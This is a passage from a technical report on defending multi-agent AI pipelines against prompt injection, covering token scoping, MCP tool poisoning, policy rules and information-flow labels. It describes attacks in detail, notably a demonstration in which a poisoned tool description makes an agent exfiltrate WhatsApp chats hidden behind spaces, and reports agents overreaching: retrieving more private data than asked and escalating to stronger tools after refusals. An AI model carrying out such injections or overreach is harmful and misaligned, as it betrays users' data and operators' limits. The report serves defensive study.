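Developers in a hurry might instead give the five components one API key for mail, contracts and payments. Only the agents' own code would then enforce the narrow permissions. Anyone who found the key in the reporting agent's log could schedule payments, and the payment system would record the same caller as for a legitimate payment. Once the company noticed the theft, it would have to replace the key everywhere at once.

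Forwarding the clerk's full token is a subtler mistake, because each agent may still have its own identity. Suppose the planner attaches the run token to every request and every tool accepts it. The retrieval agent passes it to `search_contracts`, which another company hosts. For the rest of the hour, that company, or a thief who reads its logs, can schedule payments in the clerk's name. Kasselman and colleagues describe such a theft, in which an attacker finds a token in a log or crash dump and reuses it with a larger amount.

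If the tools check the audience field, the payment tool will reject a token issued for the contract store. Binding the token to a key that only the rightful agent holds means a thief needs the key as well. The authorization server should also require proof of identity at each token exchange. Jones and colleagues warn that without this proof, anyone who steals a token can exchange it for others.

### Tools that describe themselves

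Agents reach many of their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside services. An MCP server gives each tool a name, a description in English and a list of arguments. The agent's software puts the descriptions into the model's context so that the model can choose among the tools. The model therefore reads text from whoever runs the server before it calls any tool. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) argues that controls that act only when a tool runs come too late.

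In April 2025, Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) named this attack tool poisoning. Six days later, the company's *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated it. The researchers connected an agent to a genuine WhatsApp server and to their own server, which offered a tool called `get_fact_of_the_day`. At first the tool's description promised a random fact, and the user approved the tool. On its second launch, the server supplied a different description, which instructed the model to send every WhatsApp message to a certain phone number, supposedly a proxy, and to include the user's recent chats.

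The agent obeyed and sent the chat history through the genuine WhatsApp tool. It never called the attacker's tool, so isolating that server's code would have made no difference. The user had to confirm the message, but the confirmation window appeared to show only a short greeting. The stolen chats were far to the right, after a long run of spaces, and the window hid its scrollbar.

Clients at the time didn't tell users when a description changed. Pinning would have closed that gap. The agent's software stores a fingerprint of each approved description and blocks the tool if the text no longer matches. Signing and review are the other common measures, and each covers different cases:

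| Attack | Pinning | Signing by the publisher | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher alters the description after approval | Blocks it | No help, since the publisher signs the new text | Helps only if repeated at every change |
| Someone else alters the description on its way to the agent | Blocks it | Blocks it | Helps only if repeated at every change |
| The description is malicious from the start | No help | Shows who published it | Catches obvious cases |
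| The server's code changes but the description doesn't | No help | No help | No help, unless it covers the code |
| A tool's result contains the instruction | No help | No help | No help |

Pinning is cheap, but every honest update now waits for a reviewer.

Invariant Labs also tested the attack in the table's last row. With no malicious server installed, they sent the user a WhatsApp message containing similar instructions. The agent read it while listing recent chats and leaked the user's contacts. This attack took more work than poisoning a description because the message had to imitate the end of a data record. The researchers suggest that models may have learned to give tool results less authority than tool descriptions. If so, attackers gain more from altering a description than a result, which is a reason to pin descriptions.

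The invoice pipeline's layout gives it some protection. Only the retrieval agent reads the description of `search_contracts`, so a poisoned description can't directly change whom the payments agent pays. But the retrieval agent also uses `read_vendor_record`, and the poisoned text could make it report a false account as the one on file. A later check of the invoice against the reported vendor record would then find a match.

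### The standards in late 2026

The current authorization rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) date from July 2026. MCP's *Authorization* (2026) doesn't require servers to support authorization, but a server that does, and that agents reach over the web, must accept only tokens issued for it. MCP's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids a server to pass the agent's token on to another service. The server must get a separate token for that service. Token exchange is the obvious candidate for this, but according to tianpan.co's *OAuth in MCP* (2026), the protocol doesn't specify how a server should get the token on the user's behalf, and companies are improvising.

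One of the rules can work against least privilege. When an agent lacks a right, the server can name it, and the agent's software requests a new token that adds it to the existing rights. This avoids repeated logins, but an agent that works all day accumulates rights and never gives any up. An injected instruction could also trigger such a request. The rules let the software handle the refusal in other ways, and stopping seems safer for a pipeline with a fixed job. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) lists six changes to authorization in the July revision, including a requirement to check which authorization server sent a response whenever the response names one. Tabata regards all six as established OAuth practice applied to agents.

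The A2A (Agent2Agent) protocol connects agents with each other. Each agent publishes a card listing its address, its abilities and the kinds of login it accepts. AG2's *Card Signing* explains that anyone who can alter the card could redirect calls to another host or remove a login requirement. Version 1.0 supports signed cards, but *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* notes that signing is optional and that clients "should verify signatures when present". An attacker could presumably avoid this check by removing the signature, unless the client refuses unsigned cards. The client's operator also has to decide whose signatures to trust.

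The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, is still working on standards for agents. Its working group on workload identity adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and has replaced it with its own version. Standards for delegation chains are less settled. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, point out that the existing standard allows a list of earlier actors but gives no common rules for building or checking one. They propose six versions of such rules, three of which require each agent to sign its own step. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, separately proposes how tokens should represent the user and the acting agent. Both are individual drafts, so a company that needs checkable chains today must choose its own conventions.

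NIST is at an earlier stage. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, mostly ask questions, including how to handle delegated authority, how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, and what limits the damage after a prompt injection. Their project would begin with agents inside companies and leave agents from untrusted outside sources for later. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The NCCoE, which runs the project, has released a summary of the responses, but its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still lists the project as soliciting comments ("SI", for "Super Intelligence", is the page's term for AI). The practice guide, NIST's planned final product, is probably some way off.

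### What a valid chain leaves out

A valid identity chain does not show that the user wanted a request made. Even with delegated tokens, the payments agent is still a confused deputy. If the clerk approves the run at 9:00 and the poisoned invoice arrives at 9:20, the payment token will permit exactly one payment, to the attacker's account. When the clerk authorized the planner to have suppliers paid, this invoice did not exist, and the token does not show whether she would have wanted to pay it.

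Neither the supplier nor the intake agent appears in the chain. In Prasad and colleagues' scheme, an agent joins the chain when it uses its authority to call the next agent, and the intake agent only answered the planner's question. Even a perfect signed list would therefore omit the two parties that determined where the money went. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say their draft doesn't cover whether a request's content is safe.

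An agent receives its task in ordinary language, such as "pay this week's invoices", and something has to turn that into a list of rights. Kasselman and colleagues also leave this step outside the scope of their draft, although it loses much of what the clerk meant. She presumably meant genuine invoices, paid to the accounts on file, but the right `payments:schedule` expresses neither condition.

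Asking her to confirm each payment would tie the token more closely to her wishes. Kasselman and colleagues want the authorization server to obtain the approval itself, for example through a notification on her phone, and don't accept a click in the agent's own window as authorization. A notification that showed the full account number would avoid a misleading window like the one in the WhatsApp demonstration. But NIST warns that people who receive too many requests start to approve them by reflex, and a clerk with 200 invoices to confirm would probably stop comparing account numbers long before the last one.

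## Limiting which tools and arguments each agent can use

The clerk can't reliably compare 200 account numbers, but software can if someone has specified which calls each agent may make. These rules can limit an agent's tools, the arguments it may pass to them, the total it may spend and the time it has to spend it.

### From 25 grants to five

If each of the invoice pipeline's five components could call all five tools, there would be 25 grants. The task needs only the five that the pipeline already has, and the other 20 would mainly help an attacker. With all 25, the intake agent could pay the attacker as soon as it read the PDF, so the attack would take one step instead of the current three.

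Removing extra tools is safer than instructing the model not to use them, because models don't reliably follow such instructions, even when nobody is attacking them. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *OverAct*, gave seven models requests that involved private data, and all seven retrieved significantly more than the request authorised. The specificity of the request was the best predictor of how far they overreached. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) found that most of eleven models sometimes chose a more powerful tool when a weaker one would do, and that they did so much more often after a tool had failed. A refused call may look to the model much like a failed one, so a rule that blocks one tool may lead the model to try a more powerful one if it is available.

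A list of allowed tools is easy to write but coarse, because it doesn't restrict the arguments an agent passes to those tools. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested defences on tasks from AgentDojo, a standard test of agents that face injected instructions. It presented the defences with calls that a task didn't need and recorded which ones they would allow, whether or not an agent would ever have made them. A list of the tools needed for each task left 99 of 609 attacks open. Rules that also fixed the exact arguments, written from the benchmark's own solutions, left one open.

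In one task, a user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the standing order for the rent. The notice also contains an injected instruction to redirect a different standing order to the attacker. Both changes use the same tool, so a tool list has to allow both or neither. However, rules that specified exact arguments blocked at least one necessary call in 21 of 92 tasks, even with the correct answers available.

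### One rule for one payment

A policy language lets security staff write such rules separately from the agents' code. Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U (2026), in *guardscope*, list Rego, Cedar and CEL as the languages in use. A Cedar rule, as *AutoCedar* (2026) sets out, has an effect (permit or forbid), a scope (who may do what to which resource) and optional conditions. A rule for the payments agent could look like this, with amounts in cents:

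```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"payments-agent",
  action == Action::"schedule_payment",
  resource == Tool::"payment-tool"
)
when {
  context.account == context.account_on_file &&
  context.amount > 0 &&
  context.amount <= context.left_on_contract &&
  context.amount <= context.left_in_daily_budget &&
  context.now < context.run_expires
}
unless { context.invoice_already_paid };
```

The agent supplies only the account, the amount, the supplier's number and the invoice number. Code at the policy enforcement point has to fill in everything else from the company's own systems. It must also look up the account on file itself instead of accepting the retrieval agent's report, which a poisoned tool description could have falsified.

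The budget needs a separate counter to keep the running total because, as Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) point out in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Cedar is stateless, meaning that it judges each request without any memory of earlier ones. The counter should reserve the money before the payment goes out, since two requests that arrive together could otherwise both be checked against the same remaining 5,000 euros and both pass. The expiry time can match that of the clerk's one-hour run token, so that a payment request at midnight fails even if it meets every other condition.

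The rule for `send_email` can be much shorter, because the reporting agent emails only the finance department. Allowing only that recipient blocks the theft of the contracts, even if the hidden text survives all five steps. A similar condition could restrict `search_contracts` to the supplier whose invoice the pipeline is processing.

These limits don't help if an agent can act without passing through the enforcement point. Toyoda and colleagues list 15 paths by which an agent can act, including calls to tool servers, background processes and direct network connections. The simplest kind of gateway between an agent and its tools is guaranteed to check only one. Five of the paths bypass every design they consider except monitoring in the operating system's kernel. Most of these findings come from analysis, as their experiments covered four of the paths. The payments agent needs only one path,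 so a builder can close the others. That is much harder for a coding agent, which needs a command line.

### Progent: rules that change during a task

The invoice pipeline does the same job every day, so it can keep the same set of rules, but a general assistant gets a different request each time. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to draft rules for each task and ordinary code to enforce them.

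A Progent rule allows or forbids calls to one tool under conditions on the arguments, and names a fallback for calls that it blocks. The conditions can compare numbers, look for a value in a list or match a text pattern. Slightly simplified, a rule for one invoice could be:

```
allow schedule_payment
when { account == "XX-4471" and amount <= 4200 }
fallback: request user inspection
```

The system then works as follows:

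1. Before the agent starts, a model reads the user's request and the list of tools and drafts a policy. It has not yet seen any results from tools.
2. When the agent proposes a call, the code finds the rules for that tool and tests the forbid rules first, then the allow rules. The first rule whose conditions hold decides the matter. If none applies, the code blocks the call.
3. The agent normally receives an error message with the reason and carries on. A rule can instead end the run or ask the user.
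4. After each call, a model judges whether the policy might need updating, without seeing the call's result. If so, a model reads the result and drafts a new policy.
5. A solver, which is a program that decides whether logical formulas can be true, compares the old and new policies. A change that only removes permissions takes effect automatically. Any other change needs approval.

If A(P) is the set of calls that the current policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect without approval only when A(P′) ⊆ A(P). Swapping one permitted account for another therefore needs approval, even though the number of permitted accounts stays the same. Between approvals, the set of permitted calls can only stay the same or shrink.

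Deciding whether to approve a broader policy is still hard. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to do whatever is on a to-do list in Alice's email. The first policy allows the agent only to search for that email. The list requires reading recent emails and posting a summary on Slack, so the policy has to be expanded. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker. Following that instruction would also require expanding the policy, and it reaches the agent through a tool's result, just as the legitimate request did.

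On AgentDojo, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% and maintained utility, the share of legitimate tasks completed. GPT-4o served as both the agent and the policy writer. To simulate a careless user, Shi and colleagues had the system approve every policy expansion. This makes the result more impressive, but it also means the solver's check stopped nothing. The protection came from a model that wrote narrow rules, and attacks mostly failed to make it widen them. The first policy without updates cut attack success to 2.5%, and a careful human reviewer brought it to zero. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer had fairly little to check.

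Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, object that the updates still depend on a model to filter malicious instructions out of tool results. The solver addresses this objection only if the approver sometimes rejects updates. An unattended pipeline should accept updates that narrow the policy and reject all others. Narrowing the policy is useful. When Sharma and colleagues kept Progent's first policy fixed, it let through 56% more unneeded calls, weighted by potential harm.

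The 39.9% baseline is also dated, since it comes from an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Sharma and colleagues report that AgentDojo's usual attack no longer succeeds against their undefended agent, which ran on a recent Claude model. A low attack success rate therefore no longer shows that a defence is tight. By Sharma and colleagues' own measure, Progent left 34 of the 609 attacks open when Claude Sonnet 5 wrote its policies. In the rent task, it allowed the correct change to 1,200 but would also have let the agent set the rent to zero.

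In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues published a reproduction that used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as both agent and policy writer. They used eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings and ran everything three times. They tested the standard attack and an adaptive one designed with knowledge of the defence. The adaptive attack disguised the malicious action as a necessary, already authorised step so that the policy writer would permit it.

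| | No defence | Progent | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attack success, Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attack success, workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Attack success, mean** | **25.8%** | **4.2%** | **2.6%** |
| **Utility under attack, mean** | **45.2%** | **27.1%** | **25.8%** |

The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one, probably because its softer wording also made the agent less likely to follow it. So the test is weak evidence about what a better attacker could do.

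The loss of utility is more worrying. It came entirely from the Slack and workspace tasks, while utility on banking tasks stayed at 31.9%. A likely cause is that the small model wrote poor policies, since Shi and colleagues saw little loss with GPT-4o. Similarly, Sharma and colleagues found that the task completion rate stayed at 87.6% when Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the policies but fell to 82.5% when the smaller Haiku 4.5 did. Progent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task in the reproduction, whereas a fixed rule like the one for `schedule_payment` needs none.

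### CapScope: a separate limit for each agent

Shi and colleagues also tested Progent on a team of seven agents, with one policy for the whole team. It stopped more than 95% of the attacks that had succeeded without it. But a shared policy has to let every agent do whatever any one of them needs to do. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) presents CapScope, a system for coding agents designed to remove this weakness.

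In the CapScope example, a developer asks agents to fix failing tests. One agent, the runner, runs the tests, and another, the patcher, edits the code. The test output contains a fake notice with instructions to replace a signing key in a source file. The runner reads it and tries to make the change. A policy shared by all the agents would allow this, because fixing the tests requires editing source files. Under CapScope, only the patcher can write to those files, so the runner's attempt fails.

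A capability is traditionally an unforgeable token that identifies a resource and grants the right to use it in specified ways. In CapScope, capabilities are entries in a table that the model can't read or edit. Each entry combines an action type (read, write or execute) with a scope, such as the files under `src/` or commands that begin with `pytest`.

Before any agent opens a file, a model reads the developer's request and the names of the project's files, and proposes the capabilities the whole task will need. Ordinary code validates the proposal and fixes it as the upper limit. When the orchestrator, this system's planner, assigns a subtask, it requests capabilities for the agent that will do it. The code drops any that exceed the limit, then checks each of the agent's calls against the capabilities that remain. It also splits compound commands into their parts, so permission to run `pytest`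 doesn't cover a second command attached to it.

Bouras and colleagues tested this on five small Python repairs. They put the injection in one of five places and ran each combination three times. With no limits on the agents, the injected action took effect in 47 of 75 runs. A standard list of forbidden files and commands made almost no difference (46 of 75), because the injected actions looked like ordinary project work. A shared policy tailored to the task reduced the number to 33, and CapScope reduced it to 3.

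| Where the injection was | Shared task policy | CapScope |
|---|---|---|
| README file | 7 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| `AGENTS.md` | 11 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Skill file | 7 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Comment in the source code | 4 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Output of the tests | 4 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

All three successful attacks came through `AGENTS.md`, a file of project instructions that the software loads automatically. Bouras and colleagues write that an attack can still succeed in two ways. A capability may be wider than the subtask requires, or the injected text may influence how the orchestrator describes the subtask, so that the new agent gets a capability the attacker wants. The invoice pipeline would have the second problem if its planner, which reads outside text, could choose the payments agent's rights. Giving the payments agent a fixed set of rights avoids this.

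CapScope completed 68 of 75 repairs, compared with 72 when there were no limits. In two of the failures, the ceiling excluded the write access the repair required. The average run took 316 seconds instead of 145, partly because agents kept trying after a refusal. The model proposed the injected action in 34 runs, repeatedly in 27 of them. Progent's default error message, which prompts the agent to try other tools or arguments, seems a poor choice for payments. Stopping work on the affected invoice would be safer. These figures come from one inexpensive model and very small projects, so the lost repairs and added time could be quite different on a large codebase.

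### Who writes the policy

Progent and CapScope rely on a model to draft their policies. The alternatives are to have staff write them or to derive each permission directly from the user's request.

Hand-written rules are the hardest for an outsider to tamper with, but *ToolGuardian* (2026) warns that a rule which always gives the same answer may give the wrong one, for example because its author forgot an exception. Writing rules by hand also takes more work as their number grows. Mondl and colleagues describe a project on medical records in which researchers hand-coded 23 of the 88 rules in their policy.

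Mondl and colleagues had a model translate the same policy into Cedar, using the policy text, the agent's instructions and the tool descriptions. A program checked each draft for syntax errors, contradictions and rules that could never take effect, and a second model judged whether the draft matched the original wording. The resulting rules covered more of the policy than the 23 written by hand.

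The rules may be too strict for practical use. On ordinary tasks, the agent tried to change a record in 259 runs, and the rules blocked 253 of them. The two rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's details and get confirmation before writing. The study measured coverage, not completed work, so a policy that banned all changes would have scored slightly better. Mondl and colleagues warn that developers tend to switch off protections that are too strict.

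The third approach is the most precise. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes PAuth, a scheme in which each server works out from the user's request exactly which call it should receive. Suppose a user asks to pay a quarter of her Citi balance from her Chase account. Chase expects a transfer to Citi of one quarter of the balance Citi reports. Citi signs the balance, so the agent can't alter it. If the balance is 400 dollars, Chase will accept a payment of 100 dollars but not 101. A 500-dollar spending cap is much looser, since it would let an agent pay 499 dollars when the user said 100. In tests, PAuth accepted all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 malicious calls.

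However, it assumes that the request is unambiguous and that the user has reviewed it carefully. A request like "Pay this week's invoices" doesn't specify any amount. The mail server could sign the invoice PDF, but that signature would do little to verify the figure a model read from it.

| How the policy comes about | Who could tamper with it | Labour |
|---|---|---|
| Staff write it | Anyone who can edit the rules | Heavy at the start, and again whenever tools or business rules change |
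| A model writes it before deployment | Anyone who controls a document or tool description that the model reads | Reviewing the draft |
| A model updates it during the task | Anyone whose text reaches the agent, unless the approver refuses expansions | Reviewing expansions, about 6% of updates in Progent's tests |
| Servers derive it from the request | Anyone who gets text into the request, for example by tricking the user into pasting it | Little per call, but users must write exact requests and every server needs a model to interpret them |

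The invoice pipeline has five grants and needs only a few conditions, so staff can write the rules in an afternoon or check a model's draft. Automatic policies make more sense for an assistant whose tasks nobody can list in advance.

### Harm that the rules permit

The main objection to all these systems is that an attacker may do harm using only permitted tools and permitted arguments. Shi and colleagues say that Progent can't defend against this, and they removed two such attacks from the travel tasks before testing it. Narisetty and colleagues left it for a later study. The objection has therefore hardly been measured, but the invoice pipeline gives a way to test it on paper. With the rules above in place, six attempts would turn out as follows:

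| Attempt | Result |
|---|---|
| Hidden text gives a new bank account | Blocked, because the account differs from the one on file |
| Hidden text asks for the contracts to go to an outside address | Blocked, because the recipient is fixed |
| The supplier bills 4,900 euros for work worth 4,200 | Paid, if the contract and the budget have room |
| The supplier sends the same bill again under a new number | Paid, until the contract or the budget runs out |
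| The attacker first gets the account on file changed | Paid to the attacker |
| Hidden text makes the summary report that a person checked everything | Sent to the finance department |

The objection is correct, since four of the six attempts succeed, but the rules change who can steal and how much. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) suggests asking how much authority untrusted content can cause an agent to exercise, and whether that authority has a limit. Without the rules, anyone who could email an invoice might get any sum sent to any account. The two billing frauds now work only for a supplier with a contract, and only up to the amount left on it. Companies already compare bills with purchase orders and delivery records to catch dishonest suppliers, and the rule for `schedule_payment` could require both checks.

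The false account on file is the most serious of the four because the rule relies entirely on that record. No agent can edit it, but a person fooled by an email can, so the company should confirm any change by calling a number it already had. Rules about tools and arguments can't prevent the misleading summary, because the recipient is correct and the harm is in the wording. Ordinary code could instead compile the summary from the payment system's records, so that an injection would have nothing to influence.

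A coding agent is harder to restrict because nobody knows the correct edit in advance, so it has no equivalent of the account on file. Bouras and colleagues also acknowledge that an agent with permission to run `pytest` will run whatever code the project contains.

The overcharge shows the limit of checking only argument values. The 4,900 euros could be the price printed on the invoice or a number from the hidden text, and the payment tool receives the same digits either way. To tell them apart, the pipeline has to track where each argument came from.

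## Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

Information-flow control tracks where data came from and uses that record to restrict what a program may do with it. Computer scientists developed it for ordinary software in the 1970s, and several groups have since adapted it to agents. In the invoice pipeline, it could let a supplier's PDF fill in part of a payment without letting the PDF determine whether a payment happens or where the money goes.

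### Labels and how they combine

An information-flow label records how far to trust the data's source (integrity) and who may read the data (confidentiality). *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a planner that keeps these labels on everything an agent reads.

The simplest integrity scheme has two values, trusted (T) and untrusted (U). Anything derived from both is untrusted, so T ⊔ U = U. The symbol ⊔, called a join, gives the label of combined data. A confidentiality label can list the permitted readers, and the join then keeps only those who are on both lists. If finance and legal may read a contract, while finance and purchasing may read the vendor record, only finance may read a summary of the two:

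`{finance, legal} ⊔ {finance, purchasing} = {finance}`

A model's output gets the join of the labels of everything in its context, because any part of the context may have influenced it. One supplier email therefore makes everything the model writes afterwards untrusted, including tool calls it would have made without the email. FIDES keeps this strict rule, but Costa and colleagues mention research that relaxes it by finding a smaller part of the context that yields a comparable answer, then regenerating the answer from that part alone.

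Labels never become less restrictive on their own. Treating untrusted data as trusted requires an endorsement, usually by a person. Letting more people read data requires declassification, the equivalent step for confidentiality.

Before each tool call, FIDES compares the labels with a policy. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, call its two basic policies trusted action and permitted flow:

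- Trusted action allows a call only if the context that produced it is trusted. Any argument that matters for safety must be trusted too.
- Permitted flow allows a call that sends data only if every recipient may read the data. With R as the set of recipients and S as the set of permitted readers, the condition is R ⊆ S.

The trusted action policy would stop hidden text in an invoice from causing an email. The permitted flow policy would stop any email carrying a contract to an outside address, whatever had caused it. Permitted flow alone leaves an agent open to injection and limits only where the data can go. Kolluri and colleagues allow a call to a tool that sends data if it satisfies either policy, so that a user can deliberately email a confidential file to an outsider. The invoice pipeline never needs to do that, so its `send_email` calls should have to satisfy both.

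### Capabilities

A capability is an unforgeable token that grants a right, unlike a label, which only describes data. According to Narisetty and colleagues, capabilities remove ambient authority, which is power that a component can use at any time on any request. The payments agent has ambient authority if it can pay any account whose number it is given, and that number could come from a PDF. Under a capability scheme, the vendor-record system would issue a token for each supplier's account, and the payment tool would accept those tokens instead of account numbers. The tool would therefore reject an account number that an attacker put in a PDF, and the attacker couldn't forge a token to replace it.

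The one-minute payment token described earlier comes close to this, but the authorization server copies in whatever account the payments agent requests. If the server took the account from the vendor record instead, the token would be a capability to pay one known supplier. The token still wouldn't show where the amount came from, so a pipeline also needs labels.

CaMeL, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind, uses the word "capabilities" in a second sense. It attaches these capabilities to values, and Narisetty and colleagues describe them as records of a value's origin and permitted readers, which makes them closer to labels.

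### Hiding text from the planner

Under the strict rule, an agent can't make a payment after reading even one invoice. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison (2025) recalls the dual-model pattern, which he proposed in 2023 and which avoids this problem. A privileged model sees the user's request and can call tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. Its answers go into variables with names such as `$VAR1`, which the privileged model can pass along without seeing the contents.

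FIDES builds on this pattern. It creates a variable only when showing the data would make the planner's context less trusted or more confidential, so the planner can still read trusted results directly. Costa and colleagues illustrate the method with a user who asks an agent to read three emails and, if one requests a meeting, add it to the calendar:

1. The planner calls `read_emails(number=3)`. Because the emails are untrusted, the software stores them and shows the planner only a name, `#read_emails_0`.
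2. The planner asks the quarantined model whether there is a meeting request, and allows only true or false as the answer. The answer goes into a second variable.
3. The planner opens that variable and sees `true`.
4. The planner asks the quarantined model for the date, time and participants in the format the calendar expects. It leaves this third variable closed.
5. The planner calls `set_event` with the name of the third variable. The software replaces the name with the contents, compares the labels with the policy and makes the call if the policy allows it.

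Opening a variable gives the planner's context that variable's label, so step 3 would normally rule out step 5. FIDES avoids this by recording an answer's type in its label. A true-or-false answer carries one bit of information, a choice from a short list carries slightly more, and free text has no limit. A policy can then allow untrusted true-or-false answers but reject untrusted free text. The planner can also open the emails themselves, but after that it can't take actions that require a trusted context.

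Costa and colleagues correctly reason that a single bit is unlikely to carry an injection, but an attacker may only need to control that bit. If the planner asks the quarantined model whether an invoice matches the contract, an attacker who can make it answer "true" can obtain the whole payment. Restricting the format has a similar weakness. An 18-digit account number is too short to contain an instruction in English, but its roughly 60 bits are enough to identify any account in the country.

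### What FIDES achieved on AgentDojo

On AgentDojo, attackers succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent running GPT-4o. They succeeded 21 times against an agent with FIDES's variables but no policy checks, because the planner could still open a variable and follow instructions inside it. With the checks on, no attack succeeded against either agent, so the security came from the policies. The variables' main benefit was recovering utility lost to the policies.

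| Share of tasks completed, no attack | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% |
| FIDES with checks, on o1 | 64.5% | 68.0% | 56.2% | 54.3% | 60.8% |

FIDES scored 8 points higher than the ordinary agent with checks, the comparison that Costa and colleagues emphasise, but 34 points lower than the ordinary agent without checks. The latter gap was about 23 points with o1, an early reasoning model that handled variables better. Many of the failures were by design, since several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policies exist to prevent.

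Kolluri and colleagues think it is unfair to compare against an unchecked agent, because companies that care about security have a person approve each consequential action. They counted the tasks that agents could finish without any approval. With o3-mini, an agent that needed approval for every consequential action finished 24.3% of tasks this way, FIDES finished 50.1%, and PRUDENTIA, a version of FIDES whose planner knows the policies, finished 59.1%. All these models are old, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes with variables.

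The count of zero successful attacks is weaker evidence about a real deployment than it seems. AgentDojo has no labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, which made the labels correct by construction. The tests also left out restricted answer formats, and the payment policy checked only whether the planner's context was trusted, not the labels on the arguments. That policy would have allowed a planner that had never read a poisoned invoice to pass the attacker's account number to the payment tool inside a closed variable.

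### The invoice attack with labels

The invoice pipeline therefore needs the stricter version of trusted action, which also checks arguments. The planner starts from the clerk's instruction, which is trusted. The PDF goes into a variable, and the quarantined model extracts a few fields from it. The arguments of `schedule_payment` then look like this:

| Argument | Source | Label | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
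| Supplier | Sender's address, which the mail server has authenticated | Trusted | Must be an approved supplier |
| Account | Vendor record for that supplier | Trusted | None, since the PDF's account number is never an argument |
| Amount | PDF | Untrusted number | Must fit within the contract and the daily budget |
| Invoice number | PDF | Untrusted short text | Must be new |

The supplier's identity comes from the email address because FIDES labels a tool's result by joining the labels of the data the tool read and the arguments it received. If the supplier's number came from the PDF, the account on file would be labeled untrusted, even though nobody had tampered with the record. That label would be correct, because an attacker who can choose which record the tool looks up can choose which supplier gets paid. A company that can't rely on email addresses could instead accept an untrusted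 choice from its list of approved suppliers. The worst outcome would then be a payment to the wrong approved supplier.

With these rules, the hidden request for the contracts fails at the first step, because the only model that reads it has no tools and can return only the requested fields. The instruction to pay a new account fails too, because the account comes from the vendor record. As with the Cedar rule, this works only if the account on file is genuine.

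The amount is harder to handle because the pipeline could never pay an invoice if the policy required every argument to be trusted. Where a purchase order fixes the price, the company should pay that price and use the PDF only to detect disagreements. For work billed by the hour, there is often no trusted figure, so the pipeline has to accept the untrusted one up to a cap. The overcharge from 4,200 to 4,900 euros therefore still succeeds if it stays within the contract's cap. Labels also don't show whether the 4,900 was printed on the page or hidden in white text, since both came from the same PDF. To distinguish them, the text extractor would have to label invisible text differently or discard it.

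### Prompt Flow Integrity

FIDES blocks a call that breaks its policy. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) describes a system that instead asks the user whether to allow such a call. The system has a trusted agent with full powers and an untrusted agent that reads outside text. Unlike a quarantined model, the untrusted agent can have tools, such as web search or access to a public folder, as long as they reach nothing sensitive. The trusted agent sees placeholders such as `#DATA0` in place of outside text.

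Two checks monitor the placeholders. One raises an alert when outside data is about to enter a privileged tool call or the final answer, and the other does so when the trusted agent tries to read outside text as instructions. For example, a user might ask an agent to find and follow a program's installation guide. A fake guide can contain a command that installs malware, and the attack needs no injection because the user asked the agent to follow the guide. The second check stops the agent and shows the user the text and its source.

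In tests with GPT-4o on an extended version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded on 81% of tasks against an ordinary agent and on none against Prompt Flow Integrity. Kim and colleagues counted an attack as stopped whenever the user got an alert, so that result depends on the user never approving a harmful action. Without attacks, the ordinary agent completed 81% of tasks and Prompt Flow Integrity completed 62%. In over half of the failures the researchers analysed, across four models, the trusted agent had misused a placeholder. Responses with Prompt Flow Integrity also took 63% longer and used 91% more tokens.

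The system raised 1.5 alerts per task, compared with 4.1 for an agent that asks about every tool call. Kim and colleagues report no false alarms, but they count an alert as justified whenever a privileged call contains outside data, even if the data is harmless. In the invoice pipeline, every amount comes from a PDF, so every payment would raise an alert and the clerk would again face 200 confirmations. She could set the system to always trust a source, but then the next poisoned invoice from that source would reach the trusted agent as plain text.

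### PACE

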